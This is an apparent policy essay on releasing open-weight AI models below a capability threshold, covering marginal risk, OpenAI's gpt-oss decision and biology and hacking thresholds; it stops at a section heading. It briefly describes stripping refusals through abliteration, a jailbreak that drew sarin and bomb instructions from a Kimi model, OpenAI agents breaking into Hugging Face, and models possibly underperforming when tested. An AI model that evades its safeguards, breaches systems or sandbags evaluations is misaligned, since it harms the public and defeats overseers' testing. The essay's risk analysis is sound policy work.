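# Open release below a capability threshold: a proposed settlement between competition and misuse concerns

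## Open-weight models and the dispute over releasing them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. People can use closed models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, only through a service run by the developer or a partner, without receiving the weights. For several years, researchers, companies and governments have disagreed over whether developers should keep publishing weights as models grow more capable. One proposed settlement would let developers publish weights by default and restrict publication only for models that pass some threshold of dangerous capability.

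The disagreement reached the White House in July 2026. On July 16 Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up, announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and promised to publish the weights by July 27. The launch post, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), places the model behind two closed ones, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and ahead of everything else the company tested. That is very close to the frontier, meaning the most capable models in existence at a given time. In a test of rebuilding software projects from scratch K3 scored 77.8, against 76.8 for Fable 5 and 77.6 for Sol. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, it scored 43.5 against Fable 5's 53.3. Developers who compared outputs blind preferred K3 to every leading American model for front-end coding, Axios reported in *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level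 results* (2026). Some of the wins need a discount, though. K3 beat Fable 5 by 42 to 35 on one coding test, but a footnote in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card admits that Fable 5 hit "fallbacks" on 35% of those tasks, which may have lowered its score. (A fallback hands a request that Fable 5 refuses to an older Anthropic model.)

Four days after the launch, Axios cited unnamed sources in *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) to report that the administration was showing signs it could ban leading Chinese models. Most of what the sources described fell short of a ban. In 2025 officials had considered putting Chinese AI companies on the Entity List, a Commerce Department blacklist that would cut off American access without a licence, and issuing an executive order to make American companies that host Chinese models liable for security breaches. Colleagues who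 wanted light regulation stopped these plans, but some of those colleagues had since left.

K3 revived the push. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable, meaning training its own model on Fable's outputs. Senior officials debated sanctions, a blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese firms, then backed off after an outcry from the technology industry, according to New York Times reporting relayed in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. Zhou (2026) noted in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* that by mid-October the government had not blacklisted anyone over open models.

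### What a downloader gets

Weights are the numbers that determine what a model outputs for a given input, and training adjusts them using enormous quantities of examples. A customer of a closed service sends requests to the developer's computers, where the developer can filter them, record them or close the customer's account. Someone who has the weights can use the model without an account. The US telecommunications agency NTIA, which studied open weights under a 2023 presidential order, explains that people who download a model can fine-tune it (train it further on their own data), compress it or merge it with others, all with far less money and skill than it takes to train a model from scratch. They can run it on their own machines, so a hospital or a bank need not send its records to anyone else. They can also use fine-tuning to remove the model's safeguards and then share the altered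 version. The developer can't see any of this or recall the model. A platform such as Hugging Face, the main public library of models, can delete its own copy but not the copies people have already saved. In 2023 the French company Mistral AI released a model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing network that has no central operator to receive a removal order.

Anyone can download K3, but it is hard to run. The weights take up 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, and Moonshot AI recommends running them on 64 or more specialised chips. Most users will therefore rent K3 from a hosting company, which authorities can identify and serve with legal orders. NTIA similarly argues that legal orders are more effective for large models in general because these models are more likely to depend on commercial data centres. One engineer at the Chinese developer Zhipu went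 further when he spoke to Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*. He argued that publishing China's biggest models changes little for Chinese security, because hardly anyone has the computing power to deploy them at a threatening scale. That argument is more reassuring about mass deployment than about a person who wants help with a single attack and needs only one working copy on rented chips for a week.

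### The competition concern and the misuse concern

People who defend open models on competition grounds think the market has too few sellers. David Sacks, an outside AI adviser to the White House, wrote that the leading closed developers were "already a duopoly in terms of AI model revenue" and wanted the government to remove their open rivals. On July 22 a group of 179 start-ups told the administration that cutting them off from foreign models would "function as a tax on intelligence" (quoted in The Straits Times, *Trump under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge*, 2026). They worry about dependence as well as price, since a closed supplier decides what its customers may do with the model and whether they keep access to it. Cheung and Wang report that Chinese scholars make the same complaint about American suppliers, arguing that a user of a foreign closed model can lose service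 at any moment. K3 is weaker evidence on price than its admirers suggest. It costs $3 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input and $15 per million of output, which Axios put close to the price of Anthropic's mid-tier models. When the weights came out, Willison found that customers could already buy access to K3 from seven companies, but most charged exactly Moonshot's price.

The misuse concern is that open-weight models could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, and that their safeguards do not survive publication. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that once weights are released a developer can no longer revoke access, update the safeguards or prevent misuse, as Axios reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*. Justin Cappos, a security researcher at New York University, called the safeguards on open-weight models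 "effectively meaningless" in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. He was referring to techniques such as "abliteration", which edits a model so that it stops refusing requests; a search for "abliterated" on Hugging Face returns more than 8,000 models. The biological case rests partly on a comparison with closed models such as Claude. Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, and banned and reported the accounts, which it could do only because the requests passed through its own systems. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that the security company CrowdStrike said in October 2026 that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

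There is no serious dispute that people can strip refusals out of an open-weight model. How much extra harm results is much less clear, and some of the most vivid evidence does not isolate openness as the cause. CBS News reported that Mindgard, a company that sells AI security, spent a week getting an earlier Kimi model to produce bomb-making instructions and a recipe for sarin. But Mindgard did it by tampering with the model's instructions, and people trick closed models with clever prompts too, although the developer of a closed model has a chance to notice and fix the hole. Open-weight models can also help defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, Hugging Face used open-weight models for the investigation because the safeguards on leading closed models wrongly flagged its reverse engineering as an attack.

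Each camp also doubts the other's motives. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, described the July dispute as a "cage fight" mostly about money and market power, with security added on. OpenAI and Anthropic would gain if their cheapest rivals disappeared, which is a good reason to check their claims but doesn't make them false. More than 70 companies signed a letter in July asking policymakers not to prohibit open weights, and Amodei disputed their reasoning days later.

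### A rule with four blanks

A settlement looks possible because the two camps may care about different models. Many businesses don't need the best model. "We need something good enough," one technology executive said of the Chinese models, as quoted in The Week's *AI*. People who fear attacks worry most about the strongest systems. Developers could then publish the good-enough models and hold back the dangerous ones. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes this directly, with tiered release in which the degree of openness depends on demonstrated safety and context, and restrictions apply where there is a credible threat of misuse.

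The general name for such a rule here is capability-conditioned openness, and the level at which a model's treatment changes is the capability threshold. Stripped down, every version has the same form:

> A developer may publish a model's weights unless [someone] judges that [a measurement] puts the model above [a line]. Above the line, [a consequence] follows.

Almost all the disagreement over a release threshold is about what to measure, whether the threshold should move, who should judge models against it, and what should happen to those that exceed it. The measure could be the computing power used in training, a score on tests of hacking or biology, or an estimate of the risk that publication adds to what is already possible. The threshold could stay fixed or move with the best models available. The developer, a government agency or another outside body could judge whether a model exceeds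 it. If it does, release could be prohibited, delayed or limited to vetted users, or the developer could be ordered to remove the dangerous ability and try again.

Whether the proposal would allow K3's release depends on where the threshold is set, what it measures and who applies it. If the threshold is the level of the best closed models, K3 could be released, at least on Moonshot's own account of its overall performance. If it is the level of the best open-weight models of the day, K3 would very probably need closer scrutiny. If the threshold measures only hacking skill, general benchmarks can't show whether K3 falls below it. If an American agency applies the threshold, its decision would have little effect, because according to Cheung and Wang Washington has no legal tool for controlling published weights, and Moonshot is in China in any case.

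The following sections fill in the blanks one at a time, then consider what competition would remain under the finished rule and who would accept it. Some people reject the bargain at the outset because they object to open models being merely "good enough." AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* grants that people can easily undo an open model's refusals and that a released model may be impossible to withdraw, but still opposes keeping open models a step behind.

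### The idea since 2023

In September 2023, Elizabeth Seger and colleagues made an early full case for restriction in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, arguing that some models developers would soon build could be too dangerous to open, at least at first. The same year, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 called for a study of powerful models with widely available weights, which NTIA carried out. The agency faced a timing problem that has persisted since. Researchers mostly study models that are already out, so evidence strong enough to justify restricting a model might arrive only after its release.

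In January 2025 the American government issued its first rule on model weights, which required licences to export the weights of advanced closed models but exempted published weights. It withdrew the rule two days before it was due to take effect, as Cheung and Wang recount. Companies were meanwhile writing their own policies. In February 2025 Meta's *Our Approach to Frontier AI* praised open release for levelling the playing field and set out how the company would weigh serious risks before releasing a model. The policy contained both parts of the settlement proposed later, but left Meta to judge the risks.

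In China, the success of DeepSeek's open R1 model encouraged other developers to release open models. Zhipu, which had kept its flagship model closed in 2024, changed course after R1 came out. One of its directors told an interviewer that American customers "just don't accept your API" from a Chinese company, so the weights had to be open. Legal scholars soon proposed limits. At a roundtable held by China's Supreme People's Court in May 2026, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested three tiers: a simple filing for basic models, security assessment and export controls for frontier ones, and in principle no open release for technology that affects national security. Another scholar, Huang Li, wanted a list of banned releases, including any model whose weights could help someone synthesise the components of a biological or chemical weapon. In a speech in Shanghai that summer, the day after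 K3's launch, President Xi Jinping urged his audience to encourage open source but also warned about the pace of AI, according to The Wire China (2026).

The United States took the opposite approach, at least on paper. In August 2026, the White House settled on a framework for cooperating with developers before they release a model. Its text rules out any interpretation that would restrict open models after release, Axios reported in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). A Tech Policy Press article that month, *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, objected that a developer's business decision to publish weights should not excuse it from reducing the risks.

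In October China's Ministry of Commerce proposed an export ban on AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure or government networks, along with possible limits on deploying "world-leading" language models overseas. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent and Moonshot then cut offensive cyber abilities from new models, while Alibaba released the latest version of its flagship Qwen series without the weights. These firms have no interest in protecting Anthropic's revenue, so their caution is more persuasive than Anthropic's own warnings. The proposed ban makes this evidence less clear, though, since they may have been more concerned about their regulator than about hackers.

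On December 3 DeepSeek published a risk policy, which Liu (2026) describes in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*. The company tests every model it plans to release openly for risks in four areas (cyberattack, chemical and biological risk, harmful manipulation and loss of control), without the filters that protect its online service. It then compares the results with those of the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed models. A model that matches or beats the strongest open-weight one needs extra analysis and a committee's approval before its weights are released, and a model on par with the leading closed ones needs proof of a wide safety margin. The committee has at least seven members, drawn from DeepSeek's own management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. The company invites outside experts to attend when it thinks this is necessary.

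## Judging a release by the risk it adds

DeepSeek compares each new model with those already available because a dangerous model may add very little danger. If attackers can already download something just as good, blocking one more model deprives honest users of it without hindering the attackers. The risk a release adds to what is already possible with existing models and other tools, the baseline, is usually called marginal risk.

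Written out, it is a subtraction:

> marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without it

Suppose the chance of a serious cyberattack on a country's hospitals this year is 2% without the release and 2.1% with it (the numbers are invented). The marginal risk of the release is 0.1 percentage points, a 5% increase over the 2% that would exist whatever the developer did.

The *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) described a high-level consensus that people should judge the risks of openness relative to alternatives such as closed models or other technologies. A release can reduce risk overall, because it may also help defenders. For example, Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate the July 2026 break-in.

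### The six steps, applied to finding software flaws

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out six steps for assessing how much risk an open model adds beyond existing technology, adapted from threat modelling in computer security. They wanted to explain why researchers studying the same models kept reaching opposite conclusions. For example, an open model could give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, but so could the public internet. Whether a researcher counts this as a danger depends on whether they compare the model with the internet.

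One of their own examples is automated vulnerability detection, which means using software to find weaknesses in other software. The steps go as follows.

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. Here the attackers could be lone hackers, small groups or states, and they want to find flaws that they can exploit.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. Attackers already use fuzzers, which bombard a program with unusual inputs until it fails, and Metasploit, a free toolkit for testing break-ins. An attacker also needs only one working flaw, while a defender has to worry about all of them.
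3. Describe the defences that exist without open models. Companies layer their defences so that a single flaw doesn't expose everything. They run the same detection tools on their own code, and they pay outsiders who report flaws.
4. Look for evidence that open models add risk. In February 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which malicious users had successfully automated flaw-finding with one. They also doubted that closed models were much safer here, since security staff look for flaws all day and a developer watching the requests can't easily tell them from criminals.
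5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to any new risk. Researchers had already used language models to improve a popular fuzzer, and Google was using them to explain what malware does. Defenders also have better access to their own systems than attackers do.
6. State the assumptions. The analysis holds only if defenders keep better access to the best tools and spend money on using them, and if better models don't dramatically shift the balance towards attackers.

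Kapoor and colleagues concluded in early 2024 that the marginal risk was low, but that conclusion depends heavily on the assumptions in step 6. CrowdStrike's October 2026 report of hackers using DeepSeek's model in 14 countries belongs under step 4, although it doesn't show that the hackers would have failed without the model.

The method doesn't always favour release. When Kapoor and colleagues applied the same steps to fake sexual images of real people, they found considerable marginal risk. Open image models ran on ordinary laptops and had made it much easier for non-experts to produce pictures of a specific person, and good defences were hard to find. They also reviewed seven earlier studies of different kinds of misuse and found six incomplete. Those studies could have been right about the danger, but they had not shown that open models increased it.

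The same release can add a different amount of risk depending on the attacker, since a state hacking agency gains less from a mediocre model than a teenager does. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) argues that developers routinely leave their assumptions about attackers unstated, and proposes that they specify the attacker's skill, knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time before testing begins. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) expect well-resourced attackers to be the main concern for the largest open-weight models, because few others could afford to run and retrain them. The safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, produced the framework jointly.

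A bigger limitation is that marginal risk measures only one side of the dispute over open models. Kapoor and colleagues say their framework can't be used to decide whether to release a model, because it provides no way to weigh the benefits of openness against the risks. A regulator could know precisely how much a release adds to the risk of an attack and still not know how much competition would justify that risk. The framework also covers only the dangers someone has thought of.

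### NTIA's plan to collect evidence first

NTIA based its July 2024 report on marginal risk. It considered three policies: restricting the weights of some powerful models, monitoring them while the government prepared to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. NTIA's *Policy Approaches* lists drawbacks for each. Restriction would hamper research and could drive investment to more permissive countries, and it would achieve little if other countries kept publishing weights. Monitoring would cost the government money and burden small companies. Accepting or promoting openness would leave officials less able to understand the dangers as they developed.

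NTIA's *Recommendations* found too little evidence about marginal risk either to justify restrictions at the time or to rule them out permanently. It therefore recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it against thresholds and act when those thresholds were crossed. For each risk, officials would keep a file of early indicators, a threshold for each indicator and possible responses. The responses ranged from measures outside AI, such as controls on physical materials, to a ban on publishing certain weights. NTIA wanted restrictions considered only when the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits. Unlike Kapoor and colleagues, it therefore took benefits into account, though it gave no formula for weighing them.

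NTIA acknowledged that restrictions work best before an ability appears in an open-weight model. But that is also when there is the least evidence to justify them, and a ban would stop much of the research that could produce that evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this kind of problem the "evidence dilemma", in which governments may write useless rules if they act early or allow serious harm if they wait.

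NTIA's answer was to watch closed models. If a closed model can do something dangerous today, an open one will probably be able to do it later. NTIA called the time in between the "policymaking runway". This approach is sensible, but the runway is short. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) cites estimates that the best open-weight models trail closed ones by 6 to 12 months. In that time officials would have to spot the ability, agree that it was dangerous and get a restriction through the legal challenges NTIA expected. Kimi K3's results suggest that they might have even less time.

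The government never had much of this capacity. NTIA admitted in 2024 that it could not monitor many of the risks or respond to them effectively. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the study in January 2025. In June 2026 Zhang still found no clear mechanism for turning concern about an open-weight model into a restriction on it. The White House framework of August 2026 protects open models after release, whereas NTIA had wanted to keep the option of restricting them. The programme survives mostly as reasoning that companies now apply to their own models.

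### OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss

OpenAI published the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. It explained the decision in the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) and in a research paper by Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. Both focus on the larger model, called gpt-oss below.

OpenAI asked whether an attacker could retrain gpt-oss to reach what the company calls High capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. This is a test of absolute risk. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology, which is a test of marginal risk.

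Testing gpt-oss as released would have been misleading, because it scored zero on a set of long written questions about biological weapons by refusing to answer. OpenAI therefore used safeguard-free testing, which measures what a model can do without its refusals and filters. Its researchers trained one copy to stop refusing, and trained other copies further in biology and in hacking. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. The refusals almost disappeared, and the model kept its general abilities.

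The biology results looked like this:

| What the test measured | Expert score | How the models did |
|---|---|---|
| Written answers on the stages of creating a biological threat | 20% | Fine-tuned gpt-oss scored higher |
| Practical laboratory knowledge, multiple choice | 63% for a strong individual expert, 80% for the experts' most common answers | All models beat 63%, none beat 80% |
| Fixing errors in published laboratory procedures | 42% for the median expert | All models scored lower |
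| Fixing errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% for a strong individual expert | All models scored lower |

gpt-oss was strong on biological knowledge but weaker at diagnosing failed experiments, the kind of help a laboratory novice might need most. The specially trained copy scored three percentage points below o3 in professional-level hacking contests, and OpenAI had already judged o3, a closed model, to be below its High capability threshold. Every model scored zero in simulated computer networks when it had to work without help.

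OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss didn't reach High in either field, even after the extra training. On marginal risk, OpenAI found that on most biology tests, at least one other open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. It judged that the release was unlikely to be a significant advance over existing open models, and published the weights.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge more uncertainty than that summary suggests. They say the release may add a small amount of new biological capability, that most of their tests use harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks, and that some margins of error are several percentage points wide. The comparison with rival open models was also uneven, because OpenAI gave gpt-oss extra training and web access but mostly tested the rivals without either. A fairer comparison would probably have narrowed any lead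 gpt-oss had, which makes the conclusion about marginal risk more credible. But the models already in circulation were probably more dangerous than their scores implied, which is a concern for absolute risk.

In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel make the strongest published criticism. They object that OpenAI measured itself against "a moving target", used its own internal framework and had no external oversight. The objection about oversight goes too far, because outside specialists reviewed the testing method and OpenAI acted on half of their 22 recommendations, although it still made the final decision itself. The objection about the moving target is much harder to answer.

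OpenAI can't revisit the decision now: Casper and colleagues reported more than 3 million monthly downloads of gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face.

### How the baseline can reverse the verdict

When OpenAI began its tests, it treated DeepSeek's R1-0528 as the main open-weight rival. SecureBio, a non-profit that evaluates biological risks, found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better. Wallace and colleagues put the lead at about 3 to 5 points, even when R1-0528 could browse the web. Partway through the process, Alibaba and Moonshot AI released Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2. Once OpenAI added both to the comparison, the case that gpt-oss would advance the field largely disappeared, even though gpt-oss itself had not changed.

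| Baseline | Result for fine-tuned gpt-oss in biology | Verdict it supports |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-0528 only | Generally ahead | The release adds some capability |
| R1-0528, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 | Ahead on some tests, but no open model is best throughout | The release adds little |
| OpenAI's closed o3 | Behind on nearly every test | The release adds nothing to the frontier |

The test on unpublished laboratory procedures makes the point with a single result. Gpt-oss did significantly better than all its open rivals, so by that baseline it offered something new. It did worse than o3, so with closed models in the baseline it offered nothing new. (The two OpenAI documents disagree slightly about o3. Wallace and colleagues have the fine-tuned gpt-oss one point ahead on the laboratory knowledge test, while the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* puts o3 first. They tested slightly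 different versions of gpt-oss, which may be why.)

Whether closed models belong in the baseline depends on how much help an attacker can get from them. OpenAI compared gpt-oss in biology with a version of o3 that had no refusals and was not available to the public. The reasoning was that attackers might get similar help by tricking the public version, or by splitting a dangerous request into harmless-looking parts. If these methods work well, o3 belongs in the baseline. But if o3's safeguards mostly hold, attackers can get little help from it, and a weaker model without working safeguards could be more dangerous.

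The estimate of added risk depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose, using invented numbers, that out of 1,000 attempted attacks, 10 succeed with the best existing open model, 12 would succeed with a new open model, and 16 would succeed with a closed model stripped of its safeguards. The new model would lead to 20% more successful attacks than the existing open model, but 25% fewer than the stripped closed model. If safeguards limit the closed model to 11 successful attacks in practice, the new model would lead to about 9% more. A regulator would need to know how many attacks succeed with the safeguards in place, which is the hardest of the four figures to measure.

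Kapoor and colleagues rightly warn against assuming that closed models are safer just because they are closed. But a company that wants to publish a model would find it just as convenient to assume that closed models' safeguards do nothing. Tse and colleagues argue that a closed model can have a higher threshold because its safeguards remove some of the risk, and that developers should set more cautious triggers for open weights. On that view, matching a closed model on a test of raw ability does not prove that an open model is safe to release.

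The choice of baseline can remove a whole category of risk from the analysis. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control off their list of risks to identify because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release does. If the baseline were not releasing the model at all, loss of control would go back on the list.

A rule that only requires developers to "consider the marginal risk" leaves the choice of baseline to whoever does the comparison. Developers who want to publish have an incentive to choose the most capable baseline they can find, while companies selling closed models benefit from one that includes only open models. Under its policy, DeepSeek avoids this choice by comparing new models with both open and closed ones. Zhang notes that even people acting in good faith find it difficult to agree on a shared baseline.

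### Twenty small increases

Comparing each release with an up-to-date baseline can miss risk that builds up across releases. Wallace and colleagues caution that a series of open releases could gradually bring the field to high or critical levels of risk without any single release causing a clear jump, so they recommend looking at absolute risk as well.

Imagine a rule that allows any release that raises the yearly probability of an attack by no more than 5%. Twenty developers publish models one after another, and every release adds exactly 5% to the probability left by the one before. All twenty comply with the rule. If the probability was *p* at the start, then at the end it is:

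> *p* × 1.05²⁰ ≈ 2.65 × *p*

If twenty releases each raise the probability of an attack by 5%, a 2% chance per year becomes 5.3%. The probability more than doubles by the fifteenth release, though no one has had to justify more than a 5% increase at a time. It would still double after twenty releases if each added 5% of the original probability, so compounding isn't the main cause.

This arithmetic is a worst case in one respect, because it assumes that each model gives attackers something the previous models did not. An attacker generally needs one good model, so twenty equally capable ones might add little more risk than the first. The added risk depends on how many releases improve on the best available open model. If only five of the twenty do, the total increase is about 28%.

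Defences may also improve between releases. If they cut the risk by 3% each time, the final risk is 1.44 times the original instead of 2.65 times. If they cut it by 5%, the risk ends slightly below where it began. Kapoor and colleagues were right to include defenders' response in their steps, but a developer can't just assume that response on the day of release, and somebody has to check that it happens.

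Measurement is a harder problem. If the best existing model scores 40% on a test, a 5% improvement raises the score to 42%. Several of OpenAI's tests could not have reliably distinguished that difference from noise. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, benchmark results alone also can't reliably predict real-world risk, and for most risks there is little systematic data on how much harm AI is causing. So twenty developers could each honestly report no significant advance while the danger grew.

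Defenders of marginal risk rightly answer part of this objection by pointing out that refusing the twentieth model doesn't undo the first nineteen, and that the rule was only meant to judge the decision at hand. But this leaves someone else to track the total risk. There are a few ways to build that total into the rule.

One option is to fix the baseline at a particular date. Suppose regulators compare every model with what was available on that date and allow a total increase of 25%. In the example above, the fourth release brings the increase to 21.6% and passes, while the fifth would bring it to 27.6% and fails. But the comparison gets less realistic every year. A new company whose model only matched the fourth one would still pass. If a foreign developer had ignored the rule and published something stronger, however, regulators would keep blocking models that gave attackers nothing new.

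A cumulative budget deals with that case better. All developers would share a permitted total increase, such as 50%, and each release would use up only what it added to the models already out. Eight of the 5% releases would fit within the budget and the ninth would not. A model that only copied existing abilities would use none of the budget, so smaller companies could keep publishing good-enough models even after it ran out. But the companies that moved first could use up the whole budget on ambitious models and leave later rivals unable to surpass them, even though the rule is intended to protect competition. The budget also depends on the same weak measurements, so it would never run down if every release were recorded as "no significant advance".

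OpenAI combined the comparison with a ceiling. Under its test of absolute risk, a finding that gpt-oss could reach High would have counted against release even if Qwen and Kimi had already reached it. The ceiling prevents a long series of small steps from continuing indefinitely, provided that developers respect it after their rivals have exceeded it. Developers may face that pressure soon, since Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models could reach High if progress continued at a similar pace. A ceiling also requires someone to decide in advance how much capability is too much.

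## Setting a fixed capability threshold

A fixed threshold does not change when other developers release stronger models. OpenAI's High threshold for biology, the ceiling it applied to gpt-oss, is fixed because OpenAI compares the help a model gives with the tools available in 2021 rather than with the latest models.

Companies have had trouble telling whether their own models are above such ceilings. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) collects the wording of several ceilings and the companies' comments on them. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in biology but said it had no definitive evidence that the model belonged in that category. Anthropic said it was hard to be confident whether a model passes the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. It added that on a literal reading of the higher one, "many models already" give significant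 help. A regulator could hardly use such wording to stop a company from publishing a model. It would need to reason step by step from an attack to a numerical threshold.

### From an attack to a score

The chain has five links: a harmful task, the person attempting it, the help a model gives, a test that stands in for the real task, and the result that triggers a restriction. The help is usually called uplift, meaning the increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful task that comes from using a model. (*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids the word because it implies an improvement that the evidence doesn't always support.)

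In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues at Amazon and the company Nemesys Insights built one such chain for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anterola and colleagues built another for hacking.

| Link | Biological weapons (Gupta and colleagues) | Hacking (Anterola and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
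| Harmful task | An attack meant to cause at least 100 casualties | Taking over a company's network |
| Actor | Someone with at least one college course in the life sciences but no completed degree in them | A mid-level attacker, between petty criminals and states |
| Uplift | A better plan than people produce with a search engine | More attacks, and more of them successful |
| Test | Experts grade written plans without knowing who had the model | The model attacks a simulated corporate network in 32 steps |
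| Trigger | An improvement that is statistically significant and large enough to matter | Any complete run through all 32 steps |

Capability tests can be misleading. In Amazon's study, some plans written with the model were rated equal to expert instruction, but the researchers confirmed a material improvement over the search-engine group only for radiological weapons. A test of the model's answers alone would have made it look dangerous in more fields. The study also had one group use the model from the start, while another planned without it on the first day and used it to revise the plan on the second. A model that is useless for starting a plan could still be good at improving one.

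The next difficulty is that an attack has stages, and a model may help with the wrong ones. Anterola and colleagues write expected harm as a product:

> expected harm per year = number of attempts × chance of success × damage per success

An attacker has to get through every stage, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker has an 80% chance of producing a workable plan, a 5% chance of then making the pathogen and a 10% chance of then spreading it. The overall chance is 0.4%. A model that raised the chance of a workable plan from 80% to 100% would increase the overall chance to only 0.5%, while one that doubled the chance of making the pathogen would increase it to 0.8%. Most tests of language models measure knowledge and planning, so they may miss the help that would matter most.

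Anterola and colleagues think the physical stages are a barrier today but expect that barrier to weaken as AI systems begin to design biological molecules and direct laboratory equipment. They also point out that an attacker can often choose between routes, such as ordering synthetic DNA or taking a sample from nature, so treating each stage as a single obstacle understates the danger.

### Compute, benchmarks and trials with people

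Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, is the easiest trigger to apply. Developers know the figure early, auditors can check it against the chips and electricity used, and nobody has to test a model on dangerous tasks. Several laws use it. It also addresses an objection to testing models before release. *Thoughts on open source AI*, an older forum post, proposed evaluating models before release for any new harms they would make possible. A critic replied that outside evaluators could never assess all the models and altered versions that small groups publish. Another participant suggested covering only models trained with more than a chosen amount of compute.

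Training compute is a poor measure of danger. Two models can be trained with the same compute while only one of them learns much virology. Tse and colleagues cite studies in which models trained on data filtered to remove hazardous material resisted harmful retraining far better than models patched afterwards, and did no worse on unrelated tasks. Training compute also leaves out the computing power an attacker uses to run the model. In tests on a simulated network, raising the number of tokens a model could use from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. Compute is more useful for deciding which developers must test their models than for deciding which models they may publish. Even then, officials would have to revise the threshold as training gets cheaper.

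A benchmark score is a closer measure of the danger. Anterola and colleagues want a benchmark that models haven't already mastered, that people outside the developer have validated, and that resembles the real harm. Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, doesn't qualify because models already score about 93%. The simulated network, known as TLO, fits the criteria better. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 of its 32 steps and never finished. In April, GPT-5.5 finished in two of ten attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in six of ten. Anterola and colleagues would set the lowest threshold where models begin to finish, with enhanced safeguards for any model whose completion rate is distinguishable from zero on a budget of 100 million tokens.

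To stop one lucky run from putting a model over the threshold, Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a confidence interval for the completion rate to be above zero. This doesn't work, because the lower end of the Clopper–Pearson interval they choose rises above zero as soon as a model succeeds once, however often it fails. A model with a true completion rate of 5% would have a 40% chance of triggering the rule in 10 attempts and a 92% chance in 50. A regulator could instead require the lower end to exceed 5%. Mythos Preview would still be above the threshold on its ten attempts, but GPT-5.5 would not. The regulator would have to defend the choice of 5%, which is the argument Anterola and colleagues hoped to avoid by using zero.

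Anterola and colleagues don't propose a working threshold for biology, because they found no test that is still hard for models, widely validated and relevant to the whole path to an attack. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical laboratory problems, human experts score about 22%. Claude Opus 4 scored about 35% in May 2025 and GPT-5.5 about 52% in April 2026. A threshold set at expert performance would therefore have been crossed by May 2025, and nobody knows how much more danger the 17-point gain between the two models represents. Anterola and colleagues can describe only what an eventual threshold should look like. It might apply when a model doubles an attack's estimated chance of success, provided that the gain comes from the stages where attackers now get stuck.

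Trials with people measure uplift directly. Anthropic has run some in biology, with a doubling of participants' scores as its warning signal. Participants scored 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5. The company then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. As Anterola and colleagues point out, these were small trials reported without margins of error, so the rise towards 2 and the later decline could both be noise. Newer models may also perform worse when they detect a test. Such a trial therefore gives no sound reason to treat a model with a result of 1.97 as safer than one with a result of 2.03.

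### What novices managed in a laboratory

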